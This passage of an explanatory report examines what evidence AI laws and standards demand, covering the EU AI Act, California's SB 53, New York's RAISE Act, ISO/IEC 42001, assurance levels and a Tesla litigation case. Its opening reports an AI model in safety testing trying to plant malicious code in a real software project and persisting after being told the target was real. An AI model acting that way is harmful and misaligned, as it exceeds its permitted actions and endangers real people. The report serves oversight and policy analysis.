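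In a later incident, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In August, the institute wasn't yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, the institute had run further tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic reran the scenario from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. The package incident also doesn't justify assuming that this model will stop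 if it is told plainly that a target is real.

Anthropic found no definite cause in Mythos 5's training for why it differs from the other models. It reran part of the training with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 with the extra exercises and 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that such training reduces the problem, but it doesn't show where the problem came from, because the exercises could help even if a lack of them wasn't the cause.

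### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. The central question in the lawsuit was whether his inattention was the only cause or Autopilot had contributed.

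The car had recorded data from its cameras and sensors around the time of the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have this data. According to *The Washington Post*'s account from August 2025, the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's computer. The recovered files showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash. Tesla then found the data on its servers and denied deliberately hiding it.

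The recovery let the plaintiffs examine what Autopilot had detected before the impact, instead of relying on the driver's memory and Tesla's description. It also resolved a dispute about whether the data existed. The jury still had to decide who was to blame, including what a safer design would have done, because the data alone couldn't answer those questions. Tesla argued that the driver had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the system. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Nobody can know whether the jury would have decided differently without the recovered data.

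The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's statement only because a copy of the data had survived in the car. If the online shop's refund agent runs entirely on the supplier's servers, the shop has nothing comparable to examine. To challenge the supplier's account of a disputed $900 refund, the shop would need to receive its own copy of each trace, including the agent's reasoning, as soon as the agent finishes.

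## What do laws and standards accept as evidence?

The shop's contract could give it a right to those traces. Without such a clause, the law is unlikely to help. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on tests and logs, but most cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so suppose the supplier also sells a program that ranks job applicants, which is.

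### Tests, documents and logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Even then, a system already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. If the supplier sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to private employers in 2029 without producing the new evidence. A system built on a language model will probably change sooner, but the supplier will be the first to judge whether a change is significant.

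*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains the testing rule. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must test it before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance. This stops a provider from choosing a limit afterwards to fit its results. But the Act doesn't set the limit, so a provider could choose a lenient one if it could defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse, but testing in real-world conditions is optional.

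The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the documents a provider must prepare. They include the versions of the system and its software, the test data and methods, the test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Most published system cards contain much less. However, the documents are for regulators and official assessors, and customers have no general right to see them. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

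High-risk systems must also record events automatically throughout their lives. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. They don't have to include inputs that the system should have matched but didn't, so the minimum log is of little use for investigating missed matches.

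The hiring program's supplier has to work out which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log entries, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, aren't enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For example, a log might show that a recruiter accepted the program's ranking but not whether the recruiter had opened any of the applications. The paper concludes that such logs fall short of Article 12, but the rule is loosely worded and a supplier could reasonably dispute that reading.

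Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so an employer whose hiring program runs on the supplier's servers may have nothing to keep. The technical documents must remain available for ten years. An applicant who complains after eight months might therefore find that the record of their rejection no longer exists, although the signed test reports do.

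### When the EU requires an outside assessor

The supplier may itself assess the hiring program. Under the procedure in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the supplier checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process matches those documents. The result could be I0, the lowest grade on Srivastava's scale of independence.

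Among the uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. A biometrics provider that fully applies the EU's official technical standards can sometimes choose to assess its own system instead. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure. The 2026 amendments clarify that a high-risk label doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor if product law allows self-assessment and the manufacturer has applied standards that cover all of the Act's requirements.

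Providers that do need a notified body usually choose and pay it, as Gujarat's factories once did with their auditors. Notified bodies have to meet independence rules and answer to a public authority, which should help, but similar safeguards weren't enough in Gujarat. The amendments improve on this for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, because the Commission chooses the notified body, although the provider still pays. They don't add the random back-checks that Gujarat used.

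The AI Office supervises systems built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, preserve records, and admit inspectors who may copy files and question staff. It can also appoint independent experts. A company that refuses an inspection the Office has formally ordered can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But nothing guarantees that the Office will check a particular system before customers use it.

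### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which include testing their models and reducing serious risks. They can follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter comes much closer to the three criteria than the high-risk rules do.

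Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

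Both exceptions are understandable, because repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste scarce expertise, and sometimes no evaluator is available to hire. But the developer makes the first comparison between the two models, so if it misjudges the new one, there may be no outside evaluator involved. Even with these exceptions, outside testing is the default under the Code, which goes further than the Frontier Model Forum's advice.

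The Code also asks for tests that others can reproduce and whose results carry over to real use, and for precautions against models that underperform on purpose. After release, signatories give outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including the chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. There is again an exception for similarly safe models. The AI Office receives a detailed report on each model, but the public may get only a summary.

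Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and a developer that doesn't sign can try to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Signing also doesn't prove compliance. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union says that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of conformity.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and, with each new frontier model, publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure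 more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether they are following their framework. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith doesn't break the law even if it turns out to be wrong. A published statement is somewhat better evidence than a voluntary pledge, because developers can be penalized for lying. But the penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the threshold.

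The law does not require an outsider to check any of this. The framework must cover the developer's approach to outside assessment, and each report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. The law is better on redactions, because a developer that removes material to protect trade secrets or security must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

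New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has publication duties similar to those in California's SB 53, after amendments that brought it closer to that law. It applies from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger, and a new state office will oversee the developers. Like SB 53, the Act doesn't require an independent audit.

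Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which is law, that would give the government a larger role. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also set up evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards.

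### Certifying a process or assessing a system

A supplier may also advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get one, the supplier needs policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, and procedures for testing and monitoring. An outside certifier checks that this management system exists and works as described.

Srivastava points out that such a standard specifies what an organisation should govern and achieve, but not how a test result should lead to a decision to deploy. The refund supplier could follow a sound procedure for reviewing code and still miss the debugging phrase that skips the manager's check. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year, and the supplier may replace its model several times in that period. The certificate is evidence that the supplier is organised, which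 makes careful testing more likely, but the certifier hasn't tested whether the agent pays improper refunds.

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to build a safety case for a particular system in the surroundings where it will operate. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case should address. An independent assessor must examine the case, and the manufacturer should keep checking its assumptions against what happens on the road. The standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a permitted crash rate. Two manufacturers can therefore conform with very different evidence, so a buyer still has to read the safety case.

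### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors use "assurance" to mean an independent conclusion about whether something meets stated criteria. Their general standard for subjects other than past financial accounts is ISAE 3000. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, an article by BABL AI, an audit firm with an interest in selling such work, recommends the standard for AI. It describes four roles: the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who gives the conclusion. The responsible party can fill the first three roles, so the structure alone doesn't secure independence.

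The practitioner can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, they gather enough evidence to state an opinion positively, for example that the supplier followed its testing policy in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the supplier didn't follow the policy.

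The two sentences may sound alike to a buyer but can differ greatly in strength. Suppose a limited assurance engagement would miss a serious breach 40% of the time, a reasonable assurance engagement would miss it 5% of the time, and neither would raise a false alarm. A buyer who starts at even odds would then be 71% confident that there is no serious breach after a clean limited assurance report (a likelihood ratio of 2.5), and 95% confident after a clean reasonable assurance report (a ratio of 20). Auditors don't publish such figures, and the work behind limited assurance varies a lot, so a buyer should read the practitioner's description of the work.

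The level of assurance also applies only to whether the supplier met the criteria. Reasonable assurance that a supplier followed its testing policy is strong evidence of compliance, but it is weak evidence about the supplier's agent if the policy itself is weak. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed are a separate scale.

### Guidance for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. Evaluators can cite it when a developer offers poor terms, and readers can check evaluations against the same list of conditions. But the evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, and a developer can still hire someone who doesn't follow it.

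Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system, testing in conditions similar to those of deployment, and documenting the tests. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks. The draft is more practical than the framework but covers only these benchmarks, which are a small part of the evidence about an agent with access to a shop's money.

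Governments are trying to agree on common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its best-practice document (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the aim of a test and the kind of use it represents, because a typical user, an expert and an attacker may get very different results from the same model.

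### Should the law prescribe the evidence?

A supplier that tests thoroughly spends more than one that doesn't, and buyers often can't tell them apart. A rule that applies to every supplier removes the careless one's advantage and makes results easier to compare. Some evidence, such as a log of the hiring program's decisions, also can't be collected afterwards. Brundage and colleagues add that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies, where people don't normally have to take the seller's word.

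One objection is that companies will produce the required documents and little else. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* gives the example of a company that offers an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a record of who the reviewer is, when that person must step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

A rule can also be so narrow that few companies produce even the required paperwork. A 2021 New York City law requires independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the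 researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. A large developer can spread the cost of documents and assessors over millions of customers, while a start-up with ten customers can't. The EU's simplified forms reduce the burden, but if they leave out something an assessor needs, they also weaken the evidence. Scaling the demands to the possible harm rather than to company size would be better, since a small company's hiring program can reject as many people as a large one's.

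Methods also become outdated quickly. A law that had prescribed a standard set of exam-style safety questions in 2023 would now require a test that leading models can easily recognise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and protect their criteria from gaming. Leaving new systems out until the methods settle is also risky. Srivastava notes that US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

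These objections are much stronger against rules that fix the tests than against rules that fix the records. A 2023 rule would not be outdated today if it had required companies to set the limit before testing, keep every batch, name the exact version, disclose who chose and paid the assessor, and log each approval. Regulators could put the choice of test in guidance that they revise every few months. Companies could still treat the records as a formality, so an outsider would need to check a random sample of them against what the systems did.

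The table compares the instruments as they stood in December 2026. "Required" means required of those the instrument covers or those who choose to adopt it.

| Instrument | Independent evidence | Realistic conditions | Reconstructable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Absent for most listed uses; required for some biometric systems and products | Required in part: tests must suit the intended purpose, but real-world testing is optional | Required, though mostly without a fixed list of contents |
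| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Required, with two exceptions | Required | Required for tests; absent for individual decisions in use |
| California's SB 53 | Absent; developers must disclose any outside involvement | Absent | Absent for individual decisions; full versions of redacted documents required for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Absent | Absent | Absent for individual decisions |
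| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Required for the management process; absent for the system | Absent; the organisation sets its own tests | Event logs required unless the organisation justifies leaving them out |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Required | Required | Required for the safety case and its evidence |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Required | Absent; left mostly to the evaluator | Required in part: disclosure about the evaluation, not traces of decisions |
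| NIST's framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for tests |
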